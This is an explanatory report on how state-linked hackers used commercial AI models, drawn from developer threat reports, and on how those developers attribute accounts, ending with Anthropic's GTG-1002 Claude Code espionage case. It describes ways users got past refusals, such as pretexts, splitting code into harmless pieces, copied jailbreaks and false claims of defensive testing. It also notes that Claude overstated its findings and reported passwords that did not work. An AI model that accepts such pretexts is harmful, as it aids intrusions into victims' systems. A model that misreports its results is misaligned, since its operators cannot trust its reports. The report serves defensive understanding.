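# State hackers' use of AI models in cyber operations, as reported by AI developers

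## What AI developers can see, and how they link an account to a state

A state cyber operation is an attempt by people working for a government, as its employees or as contractors, to enter or disrupt computer systems that belong to somebody else. Espionage is the usual aim, though governments also hack to steal money, to sabotage equipment and to watch their critics abroad. Priorities differ from state to state. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes a North Korea that funds itself through cyber theft, a China pushing for self-reliance in chips and AI, and Iran-aligned operations that escalate with tension in the region. ("APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's name for a skilled group that pursues its targets over months or years, often for a government.)

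Some state hackers now use commercial AI models, and the companies that sell the models have begun to publish what they find. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in February 2024. By October 2025 it had reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts, including some used for scams and propaganda as well as hacking, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, also publish reports, Google mostly through the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG).

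Outsiders had previously learned about state hackers mainly from operations already under way, through evidence such as a deceptive email in a target's inbox, malicious software (malware) on an infected machine, or the rented server that controls it. An AI developer has records of earlier work, when the hacker is still drafting the email or debugging the code. These records are new and valuable, but they are incomplete, and linking an account to a government takes several steps of inference.

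### The phases of an intrusion

Analysts divide an intrusion into a sequence of phases called the attack lifecycle, or kill chain. The attackers first study the target (reconnaissance) and prepare tools and a pretext. They then get in (initial access), often through phishing, a message that tricks its reader into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake page. Once inside, they install software that lets them come back and send instructions, move to other machines that hold something of interest, and copy the data out (exfiltration).

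Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips*, a 2025 report from an email-security company, follows one group through much of that sequence. In April and May 2025, the group posed as a fictitious investment firm and emailed analysts at large investment banks who covered Taiwan's chip industry. A link in the email led to a download containing a backdoor, a small program that runs an outsider's commands. In a later wave, the operators looked around the infected machine using commands they apparently typed by hand, with typos. If the target seemed valuable, they then installed an ordinary remote-management product on the machine.

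Google has observed hackers using AI to do reconnaissance, develop malware and exploits, execute commands and deceive targets. How much a language model helps them depends largely on whether it only answers questions or can also take actions itself.

### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot returns text, so a hacker who asks one for a polite email in Japanese still has to copy it, address it, send it and wait for a reply. An agent is the same kind of model given tools and a goal. The model writes an instruction, for example to run a program or read a file. Software around the model carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop can run for hours without a person typing anything.

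Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations from December 2025 to August 2026 in which Claude had varying degrees of autonomy. Some users had Claude help them build malware or phishing kits. Others had it run commands inside victims' networks while a person chose each target. In the most automated cases, groups of agents searched, broke in and stole from several victims in parallel with minimal supervision, though people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic had first documented this use of agents in November 2025, in an espionage campaign run through its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic adds that autonomy is a poor guide to damage, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

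### The developer's field of view

When somebody uses a model that the developer hosts, every prompt and answer passes through the developer's servers. The developer also has the email address or phone number behind the account, billing details if the user pays, the network addresses the account connects from, and the hours when it is active. Agents leave a much longer record, because the surrounding software has to send the model the result of each step before the model can choose the next one. That is presumably how Anthropic could report that one group's agents made thousands of calls to a program that takes compiled software apart, and could count 42 targets and at least 14 break-ins for one French-speaking hacktivist.

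An AI company can see what a user asked for and what the model returned, but it usually cannot see what happens off its platform. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who, after ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, asked for pieces of code that were each harmless on their own. OpenAI judged that the developer then probably assembled them elsewhere, but could not verify this. The victim, or a security firm working on the victim's machines, usually has to establish whether the code ran, whether anyone opened a malicious email and what data left the victim's network.

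A developer also cannot see activity on other companies' models or on open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can download and run in private. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a related case from covert propaganda. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The reports also described the use of locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. If the user had not come back for help with the reports, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

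Even inside the platform, the records show what users typed, which may not be true. In the same report, OpenAI warned that its main evidence of a romance scam's impact was what the scammers typed, and that it could not check their claims about their victims and the money they took. Hackers reporting to a boss or a client have similar reasons to exaggerate.

The person using an account may not be its owner. Software connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and thieves collect these keys from careless customers. Anthropic points out that a stolen key provides cover as well as free computing, since the activity appears under the legitimate owner's name. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic in with that of their owners, so the billing records would lead to other victims.

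### From a suspicious account to a published report

Detection can begin inside the company, where automated systems and staff look for signs of abuse. Most individual requests look ordinary, however. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of prompts, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, and says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many exchanges. In one cluster of Korean-language accounts, for example, many of the accounts were active in the same narrow windows of time, and each stuck to a single technical job, which would be unusual for unconnected people.

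Detection can also begin with a tip, as OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) shows. In May 2024 a source that OpenAI considered credible reported that a group known as SweetSpecter was posing as a ChatGPT user in need of support and sending OpenAI employees emails with a malicious attachment. OpenAI's security team contacted the employees and found that existing filters had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes. Investigators then examined the servers and addresses behind the campaign and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same ones. They used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise what those accounts had asked. OpenAI banned the accounts and published the case in October. It said only that the accounts "likely belonged to" a "suspected China-based adversary", and credited that assessment to its outside source.

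The companies all ban accounts. A ban also ends the company's monitoring of the account, and the people behind it may open another or switch to a different model. Investigators therefore have some reason to finish collecting evidence first, but the user can keep using the model in the meantime. In the published cases, companies seldom disclose how long they watched an account before acting.

After banning an account, companies share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that let defenders recognise the same operation elsewhere. What else they do varies by case. Anthropic says it engaged government authorities, industry partners and victims in a case involving a criminal extortion group. In its hacking cases from October 2025, OpenAI mentions sharing indicators with partners but does not mention contacting victims. This difference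 may be partly because an agent's records can identify the organisation under attack, whereas a draft email may not name anyone the company could warn.

Publication is the last and most selective step. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it found and "aren't typical misuse". Some of the activity in its September 2026 report dated back to the previous December. The published cases are therefore an unrepresentative sample, reported months late by the company whose product the hackers used.

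### The evidence for attribution

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation. It normally starts with a cluster, a set of events that seem to belong together, and every company labels its clusters in its own way. Proofpoint uses the prefix "UNK_" for activity that it has not watched for long enough to give a permanent name. According to Insurance Journal's *China-Linked Hackers Hit Southeast Asia Diplomats, Google Says* (2025), Google uses "UNC" for activity that it has linked together but not yet categorised under another group. Anthropic numbers its "GTGs", or Generative Threat Groups. Such a label only identifies the cluster, which may be the work of a military unit, a company, three colleagues or two teams that an analyst has wrongly merged.

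Analysts then compare the cluster with what they already know. Language is the first clue in a developer's records because it is visible in every prompt. Working hours can suggest a time zone. Targets suggest who the hackers work for, since few private criminals want the email of think tanks that study Taiwan. Shared servers, email addresses or custom malware can link new activity to a group that other investigators have described.

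All of these can mislead. South Koreans, for example, also write Korean and keep the same hours as North Koreans. For the Korean-language accounts, OpenAI listed the language, activity that fitted two East Asian time zones, the themes of the work and an overlap with a security firm's report on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. It said the whole picture was consistent with what the security community understands of North Korean hackers, but that it could not independently make an attribution.

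Shared tools don't reliably identify a group, because Chinese groups pass them around. Proofpoint found one cluster targeting the same industry as an established Chinese group and using a custom backdoor that it had previously seen only with that group. It still treated the two as separate, because the cluster's other software and servers did not match the established group's habits. One probable server of the group that wrote to the investment analysts carried a security certificate that earlier researchers had found on the servers of several Chinese state-sponsored groups. Proofpoint could not determine whether the certificate came bundled with shared malware or from a common supplier of servers. Only a common supplier would imply an organisational tie, and possibly a remote one.

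AI is weakening some of these clues. Investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a sign of state resources, but Anthropic says it is no longer reliable because individuals now run campaigns that would recently have needed a team. Malware style may also become less reliable. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) discusses a group that wrote seven families of remote-access malware in several programming languages, apparently with AI help, and expects such variety to make it much harder to sort attacks by author.

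### Confidence levels, and three different claims

Attributions usually carry a confidence level of low, medium (or moderate) or high. The terms come from government intelligence work, where they describe the quality and quantity of the evidence, and a separate word such as "likely" expresses probability. Even a high-confidence attribution can be wrong. Private firms have adopted the terms without a common scale, so one firm's "medium" may not match another's.

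A confidence level also applies to one particular statement. *Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, examines two groups that phished journalists and exiled activists. Citizen Lab has high confidence that the attacks were carried out at the request of the Chinese government. It has only medium confidence that commercial firms hired by the state may have done the work. It infers this from one group's unusually wide spread of targets and the other's apparently tight budget. Both judgements draw on the same investigation, but confidence in the second is lower because it is more specific.

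The same reasoning applies to three descriptions that news coverage easily confuses. "Chinese-speaking" describes a user's language, and a developer can support it from prompts alone. It fits hundreds of millions of people with no connection to the Chinese government, including some in Taiwan. Simplified characters make mainland China more likely, though people in Singapore and Malaysia also use them.

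When a developer describes an account as "based in China", it is making a claim about location. In February 2026 OpenAI described a small set of accounts as "likely originated in China". The users connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, so OpenAI had to infer it from their habits. They wrote in Simplified Chinese while posing as staff of a Hong Kong company, where Traditional characters would be usual, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. Anthropic similarly described one group, which included two undergraduates, as Chinese-speaking operators "likely residing in Changsha", a city in Hunan province.

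The best evidence that an operation was "directed by the Chinese state" would be a contract, a payment or an order. Such documents do surface. Citizen Lab describes leaked files from the Chinese contractor I-Soon, which priced the collection of data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000. It also cites a March 2025 US indictment of twelve Chinese nationals, some of whom allegedly broke into systems on their own initiative and later sold the data to the government. Terms such as "China-aligned" and "China-nexus" are deliberately vague about how the attackers are connected to the state. Insurance Journal reported that a Google engineer expressed high confidence that the attackers in one case were "China-aligned", and added that they could be inside the government or outside contractors. Chinese authorities have consistently denied any state-sponsored hacking, according to Courthouse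 News' *Chinese state-sponsored hacking group highly active*.

### A worked example: one address in two places

Proofpoint uses the name UNK_DropPitch for the group that wrote to the investment analysts. In June 2025 the group moved on to American universities and think tanks. Over that summer another security firm, Volexity, tracked phishing in North America, Asia and Europe by a group it named UTA0388. According to The Hacker News' *From HealthKick to GOVERSHELL* (2025), this activity overlaps with UNK_DropPitch, and Volexity regards UTA0388's malware, GOVERSHELL, as the successor to HealthKick, the backdoor in Proofpoint's report. Volexity also found Simplified Chinese in the malware developers' environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*.

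Volexity suspected the use of AI because of oddities in the emails and the files delivered with them. The senders' institutions were invented, some messages mixed English, Mandarin and German, and the malware archives contained things such as nonsensical text and Buddhist chants. Volexity concluded with medium confidence that UTA0388 had used automation, "LLM or otherwise", to write and send some of the messages with little or no human oversight. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) That confidence level applies to the use of automation, not to the identity of the attackers.

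OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of banned ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and sought help with malware. Some of their programming resembled published descriptions of GOVERSHELL and HealthKick. The targets included Taiwan's chip industry, American academia and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. At least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account was reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

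The email address is the strongest single link. Opening an account normally requires the user to confirm an email address, so whoever registered the ChatGPT account could read that mailbox. Unless the phishing sender had forged the address or broken into the mailbox, at least one ChatGPT account belonged to the phishing operation or to someone who shared its mail. Another group in Proofpoint's report did send phishing emails from compromised Taiwanese university addresses, and a ChatGPT account registered with one of those might belong to a student. Proofpoint describes UNK_DropPitch's addresses as attacker-owned, which would make an innocent explanation unlikely if the match involved one of them. OpenAI identifies neither the address nor the report that listed it, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

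The match is weaker evidence about the rest of the cluster, because OpenAI reports it for "at least one" account and connects the others through overlapping activity that it does not set out account by account. A registration record also does not show that any email drafted in ChatGPT reached a target, or that code from ChatGPT ended up in working malware. OpenAI suggests only that the users tried to get help with malware code. The same users researched how to automate phishing further with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. That would fit Volexity's description of emails sent with almost no supervision, but OpenAI could not confirm that the users went ahead or which model they used.

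Volexity worked from emails and malware and OpenAI from account records, so their agreement about AI use is some corroboration. Their reports are probably not independent on everything. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, dates Volexity's report to 8 October 2025, but OpenAI had used the name UTA0388 a little earlier, which suggests that the companies had been in touch. Proofpoint, Volexity and OpenAI rely on some of the same evidence for the Chinese connection, so they are not three separate confirmations of it.

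To link the activity to a state, OpenAI cited "hallmarks consistent with" operations that serve Chinese intelligence requirements, namely the use of Chinese and the choice of targets. These are reasonable evidence of whose interests the work served, but they do not identify an employer. The matching address does not help identify one either, because a contractor and an intelligence officer would leave the same trace.

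Citizen Lab later found that a Uyghur organisation and a Tibetan activist had received HealthKick from an address that Volexity had also reported, and which was nearly identical to one in Proofpoint's findings. Both recipients had also been targets of password phishing by GLITTER CARP, one of the two groups in Citizen Lab's study. Citizen Lab mostly treats the senders of HealthKick as a separate group, so its high-confidence attribution of GLITTER CARP can't simply be applied to the ChatGPT accounts, although one passage equates Volexity's attackers with GLITTER CARP. It considers some coordination between the groups likely, but cannot tell whether it is formal, informal or the result of one customer giving work to both.

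## State-linked hackers using chatbots as assistants, 2024 to 2026

In most of the state-linked cases that AI developers published between February 2024 and the autumn of 2025, a person ran the operation and asked a chatbot for help with parts of it, as the phishing group UTA0388 did. The developers repeatedly concluded that this help saved hackers time but gave them no new offensive ability. Testing that conclusion requires knowing what the hackers asked for, what the models gave them and how they used it. The developers' reports describe the requests in detail, but their coverage of the models' responses is patchy, and they often omit how the hackers used those responses.

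### The first disclosure, February 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, published the first cases together on 14 February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) briefly describes five groups whose accounts the company had closed. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives more detail and ties two of the groups to particular military organisations.

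The investigation started with hackers Microsoft already knew. Its analysts were tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 they classed as nation-state actors. They collected activity from infrastructure that known groups used and passed it to OpenAI, so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its platform. The attributions therefore rest on years of earlier tracking rather than the content of a few prompts, but this method can only find known groups working from servers that Microsoft recognises.

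| Group | State link, as worded | What the group used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | OpenAI: "Russia-affiliated"; Microsoft: "linked to GRU Unit 26165" (the GRU is Russia's military intelligence service) | Research on satellite communication and radar imaging; basic scripting |
| Emerald Sleet | OpenAI: "North Korea-affiliated"; Microsoft: "North Korean threat actor" | Finding defence experts and think tanks; drafting likely phishing messages; understanding publicly known software flaws |
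| Crimson Sandstorm | OpenAI: "Iran-affiliated"; Microsoft: "assessed to be connected to" Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Drafting phishing emails; web and app code; research on how malware avoids detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | OpenAI: "China-affiliated"; Microsoft: "Chinese state-affiliated" | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation; commands of a kind used after a break-in |
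| Salmon Typhoon | OpenAI: "China-affiliated"; Microsoft: "Chinese state-affiliated" | Questions about intelligence agencies and prominent people; translating technical papers; fixing code |

Much of this work comes before an intrusion, during reconnaissance and phishing. One of Crimson Sandstorm's phishing drafts was made to look like a message from an international development agency, and another was meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. Some of the work involved little hacking. Microsoft thought Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites and radar might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine, and it compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to the use of a search engine.

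Microsoft mentions one refusal, which came when Salmon Typhoon asked for code with potentially malicious intent. Neither company traced a drafted email to a recipient or a script to a victim's machine. Microsoft said the joint research had found no significant attacks using the models that the two companies monitored closely.

Microsoft concluded that the hackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool". OpenAI said that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". OpenAI drew on an earlier red-team exercise, in which outside security experts tried to use GPT-4, then its best model, for harmful purposes and compared the results with what public tools without AI could already do. The account records were consistent with the results of that exercise, but they came from only five groups, some of which were still trying out a new product.

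### OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases in 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI reported on accounts that used infrastructure related to two Chinese groups, Vixen Panda (also known as APT15) and Keyhole Panda (APT5). OpenAI linked the accounts to the groups itself but relied on other investigators to link the groups to the Chinese government, describing the users as "multiple threat actors that have been publicly attributed to" China.

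Several of these users were doing reconnaissance, looking for public information about US Special Operations Command, the locations of satellite ground stations and the equipment in US military networks. Others asked for help with scripts to scan servers or guess passwords, and with setting up their own machines. One was studying how a language model could automate a penetration test, a simulated attack normally used to check an organisation's defences. The model would read the result of each step and propose the next, as an AI agent does. The users also worked on installing models such as DeepSeek locally, where a developer cannot see the prompts.

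OpenAI does not mention a refusal in this case, or any attack that used the answers. It said it had an unusually broad view of the groups' work, and it found no evidence that its models had given them abilities they could not have obtained from public resources.

The same report describes a malware developer whose operation OpenAI named ScopeCreep. OpenAI calls this person "Russian-speaking" and does not mention a government. The developer used a fake copy of a popular video game add-on to hide malware that stole passwords and login tokens from browsers. This fits ordinary crime at least as well as espionage, so the published evidence does not justify counting ScopeCreep as a state case.

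In one case, OpenAI could connect a developer's chats to the finished malware. The developer opened a ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, held one conversation about one improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. The malware was probably in use. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, though OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution. OpenAI worked with the company hosting the code to remove it. OpenAI judged that the developer was trying to work faster and that the malware's abilities were "not particularly novel".

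OpenAI also banned accounts that appeared to be used for job fraud. The users used ChatGPT to write CVs, answer interview questions and draft messages recruiting Americans who would receive company laptops and let people abroad operate them. OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, and said only that their behaviour was "consistent with activity publicly attributed to IT worker schemes connected to North Korea". In these schemes, North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. OpenAI could not tell how many of the users got jobs.

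Two months later, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described similar activity much more firmly, referring to "North Korean operatives" who used Claude to win jobs at technology companies and then do the work. Anthropic had found many of the accounts through public reporting and intelligence that partners shared privately, which may explain its greater confidence. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, and general programming another 26%.

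Anthropic concluded that these workers "appear unable to perform basic technical tasks or professional communication without AI assistance". If so, Claude gave them skills they lacked, as well as saving them time. The evidence for this is weaker than the statement suggests, because a record of prompts doesn't show what people could have done without AI. Many qualified programmers now give the same tasks to a model. Test results from before the workers had access to AI, or an employer's account of how they performed without it, would be more convincing.

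Anthropic's August report also contains a case headed "Chinese threat actor leveraging Claude across nearly all MITRE ATT&CK tactics". (MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of hackers' methods, grouped by the purpose each serves in an attack.) The heading does not link the actor to a government, but The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware*, a secondary account, calls the actor "Chinese-linked" and treats the case as an example of espionage by state-linked hackers. The targets were major Vietnamese telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Claude helped at stages from reconnaissance to developing attack code. According to this account, Anthropic assessed that the actor had compromised some of the targets.

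That would make it the most damaging 2025 case in which a model acted as an assistant. How much Claude contributed would still be unclear, since Chinese groups were breaking into telecommunications companies long before they had chatbots.

In October 2025 OpenAI was able, in one case, to compare users' requests with malware from real attacks. Users of Korean-language accounts had sought help with malware, stealing passwords from browsers and phishing emails about cryptocurrency. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware used in that campaign, but thought the same people might have been using ChatGPT while preparing their attacks.

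### What Google saw in Gemini accounts

Google's account records cover many more groups. For Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), analysts used a language model to help review the Gemini prompts of hacking groups that the company already tracked. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. Groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, including more than 20 groups backed by China, more than 10 by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. Iranian groups used it the most.

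Google compared the Chinese groups' questions to those of an IT administrator trying to save time. Many were about managing a large organisation's network, which would be routine from an employee but from a hacker suggest someone who has already broken in and wants to reach more machines or copy data out. North Korean users asked about companies and organisations in many sectors, including some that the same group had already tried to attack in campaigns Google stopped. Because those attacks came before the questions, the overlap confirms who the users were but doesn't show that Gemini helped them.

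Attempts to get around Gemini's restrictions were crude in this period. Users copied jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules) from public websites and added a request for malware. Gemini refused, and in one session the user gave up. Gemini did help with ordinary coding tasks, including some that could be useful in an attack.

Russian groups used Gemini little, and mostly for tasks that looked benign. Google suggested that they might be avoiding Western-controlled platforms, running models on their own machines, or using Russian or other Western products. Some later evidence supports the idea that they had gone elsewhere. In June 2025 Google found APT28, which overlaps with the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, using malware that queried an open-weight Chinese model.

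#### The Iranian group that exposed its own server

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes an "Iranian state-sponsored" group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros and others call MuddyWater. The group had relied on publicly available hacking tools but was now developing its own malware, using Gemini for research. When Gemini refused some requests, the users gave innocent-sounding reasons for asking. Google does not report how often this worked.

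One user then asked for help with a script that carried out encrypted instructions. The script still contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the wider campaign. OpenAI had noticed a milder form of the same problem for the attackers in the case of the suspected North Korean IT workers, who exposed each step of their work to investigators by using AI for all of it.

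In another case from the same report, a "China-nexus" actor got around Gemini's refusal to find weaknesses in a system that the actor had already compromised. The actor presented the request as part of an exercise and received information that could help to exploit the system, then kept using the same pretext for other work. Google disabled the actor's assets and strengthened the model and the filters around it. Google also noted that the same questions would have been harmless from a genuine participant in such an exercise.

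#### APT42 over three reports

In January 2025, Google reported that APT42, which it calls "Iranian government-backed", accounted for over 30% of the Gemini use by Iranian hacking groups. APT42 used Gemini to research defence experts, read up on publicly known software flaws, and draft phishing material, some of it tailored to a US defence organisation.

By November 2025, APT42 was also trying to build what Google describes as a data processing agent. An operator could ask it questions in ordinary language, and it would answer them from databases of sensitive personal information, for instance to find the owner of a phone number or track someone's travel. Hackers would use such a tool late in an operation, when they have stolen more data than they can read. Google disabled the accounts and did not report that the group had finished the tool or used it on real victims.

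APT42 appears again in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025. This time the group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to reply. It also used Gemini to debug code and develop malicious tools. Google states that the tool-building cases in this report, including APT42's, triggered safety responses, but does not say which requests failed. Google also does not link any of the three sets of prompts to a particular victim. APT42's repeated appearances suggest that closing its accounts at most interrupted its use of Gemini.

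#### APT31 and UNC6418

The February 2026 report describes a more technical use by APT31, a "PRC-based" (People's Republic of China) group. APT31 had Gemini act as a security expert, analyse possible weaknesses and draw up testing plans against specific targets in the United States. This is late reconnaissance, close to the point of breaking in. Here too, the activity triggered Gemini's safety responses, and Google disabled the group's assets. Google does not report a successful intrusion.

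The UNC6418 case shows the closest connection between chatbot use and an attack. The group used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards Google saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google does not mention Gemini refusing any requests, or report whether anyone fell for the messages. Google could see both the searches and the phishing because, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, it runs a large email service and has long tracked phishing.

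This case is limited evidence about states because Google calls UNC6418 "unattributed", and the choice of targets is the only published hint of a government's interest. The chatbot may also have made little difference, since email addresses are often easy to find with a search engine and the phishing campaign might have gone ahead anyway. In a similar case with a firmer link to a state, Temp.HEX, a "PRC-based" actor, compiled information on individuals in Pakistan and then included similar targets there in a campaign. Google saw no direct targeting as a result of that research, however, so the connection to an attack is looser.

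#### UNC2814 and APT45

By May 2026, hackers were using models to look for software flaws as well as to read about known ones, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). A group called UNC2814 had Gemini act as a senior security auditor and used it to research router software and a protocol that companies use to exchange files. Google discusses UNC2814 among groups associated with China and North Korea, but doesn't specify in that passage which country it is associated with. Google reports neither a refusal by Gemini nor a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

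APT45, which security firms generally regard as North Korean, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws one after another and check whether published exploits for them worked. According to Google, this gave the group a stock of exploits that "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". Google does not say whether the group used any of them.

### Did the models only save time?

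AI developers reached similar conclusions early on. Google wrote in January 2025 that hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". In October, Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that its cases showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. The supporting evidence was that models had refused openly malicious requests, users had struggled to get around the refusals, and the malware that OpenAI could examine used familiar methods.

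The agreement between companies is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated together, and all of these companies have a commercial interest in finding that their products do little for hackers. They also relied on the same kind of incomplete evidence. Developers usually cannot see what happens after an answer leaves their platforms, so they will find little evidence of new capabilities in the field whether or not hackers have gained any.

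A larger problem is OpenAI's standard of comparison, which was whether its models had provided anything that hackers "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". Almost everything a chatbot could tell a hacker in 2024 was public somewhere, so by that standard a model would hardly ever count as providing a new ability, even if it saved the hacker months of study.

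AI may have let some groups do things they could not have done without it. Google's November 2025 report describes a "suspected China-nexus" actor that used Gemini to work on systems it did not know well, including cloud services and Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The actor appeared to hold stolen access tokens for a cloud service and asked Gemini how to use them. Google classed this as productivity, since specialists had long known how to attack such systems. But if the actor would otherwise have had to leave the tokens unused or find a specialist, Gemini extended what it could do. The North Korean group UNC1069 likewise had Gemini write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings, which let it approach people whose language it may not have spoken.

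Saving time also matters because an espionage unit with a limited number of people can pursue more targets if each one takes half the work. Google acknowledged in January 2025 that AI allowed hackers "to move faster and at higher volume". "Productivity gains only" therefore reasonably described the methods in the early cases, but not how much harm the models might add.

In 2026 the conclusion began to change. Google still reported in February that it had seen no government-backed group achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". That is a much higher standard than "novel capabilities", and a group could gain a great deal without meeting it. In the same report, Google called language models "essential tools" for government-backed hackers' research, targeting and phishing, and said it had begun to see direct and indirect links between Gemini use and real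 attacks.

In May, besides APT45's exploits, Google described a "suspected PRC-nexus" actor that had deployed agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose their own reconnaissance tools and checked for weaknesses with little human oversight. In such cases, Google wrote, the model was "no longer merely a passive advisor". Google did not report whether the agents breached either target. It added that hackers' most common use of language models was still research and troubleshooting, as it was for other users.

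Anthropic's September 2026 report departs most clearly from the earlier view. It measures uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth rather than by whether its techniques are new. Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations it described. It said that users including a state espionage operator had run campaigns that until recently needed a team. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so its findings do not contradict Google's observation about common use. A typical state-linked user may still be asking for help with a script while a few groups hand over much of the work to AI.

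When OpenAI announced its February 2026 report, it observed more generally that malicious users typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. The covert influence operations in the report do not show whether OpenAI's earlier conclusion about hacking was right.

Both the hackers and the models had changed since OpenAI's original comparison, which covered GPT-4 answering questions in a chat window and could not show what later models would do with tools and a goal. Anthropic published the first major exception in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes agents that gained access to major technology companies and government agencies, although Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

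## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code (GTG-1002)

In mid-September 2025 one of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Staff investigated for ten days, and the company published its findings on 13 November. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

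Anthropic says Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in this campaign while people supervised, whereas hackers in the earlier cases had mostly asked a chatbot for help. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had found a criminal operation, GTG-2002, using Claude Code inside victims' networks, but people had directed that work much more closely. Anthropic believes GTG-1002 is the first documented large-scale attack with so little human involvement. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and several security researchers think the company published too little of it.

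### Detection, outcome and attribution

Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a fuller timeline at a joint hearing in December 2025, the record of which is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, then banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. The group may therefore have kept some access for up to three and a half weeks. When a congressman asked why detection had taken two weeks, Graham replied that the group had put considerable resources into hiding its activity. Anthropic also notified the authorities and affected organisations.

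The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports up to four successful intrusions, or about 13% of the targets. In some, the hackers stole sensitive information. Anthropic said the hackers had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. Nobody has published an estimate of how well human hackers would have done against the same organisations, so it is hard to say whether 13% is a good result.

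Some news coverage got the outcome wrong, either overstating or understating the group's success. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Anthropic had prevented the attack.

Anthropic's full report names China but gives no reasons, though company staff supplied some afterwards. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that the targets fitted the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.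 Graham added that the operators also took Chinese lunch breaks. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

The working pattern suggests that the hackers were salaried people in China, though not necessarily government employees. The overlap with known groups is probably stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details or named the groups, so outsiders cannot assess its high-confidence attribution. The Chinese embassy in Washington disputed the attribution.

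### The framework around Claude

The group first built a framework to automate its use of Claude Code. This program took the name of a target, divided the attack into small technical tasks, passed them to separate instances of Claude and stored the results. Claude could operate ordinary security-testing software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other programs. The operators falsely told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms.

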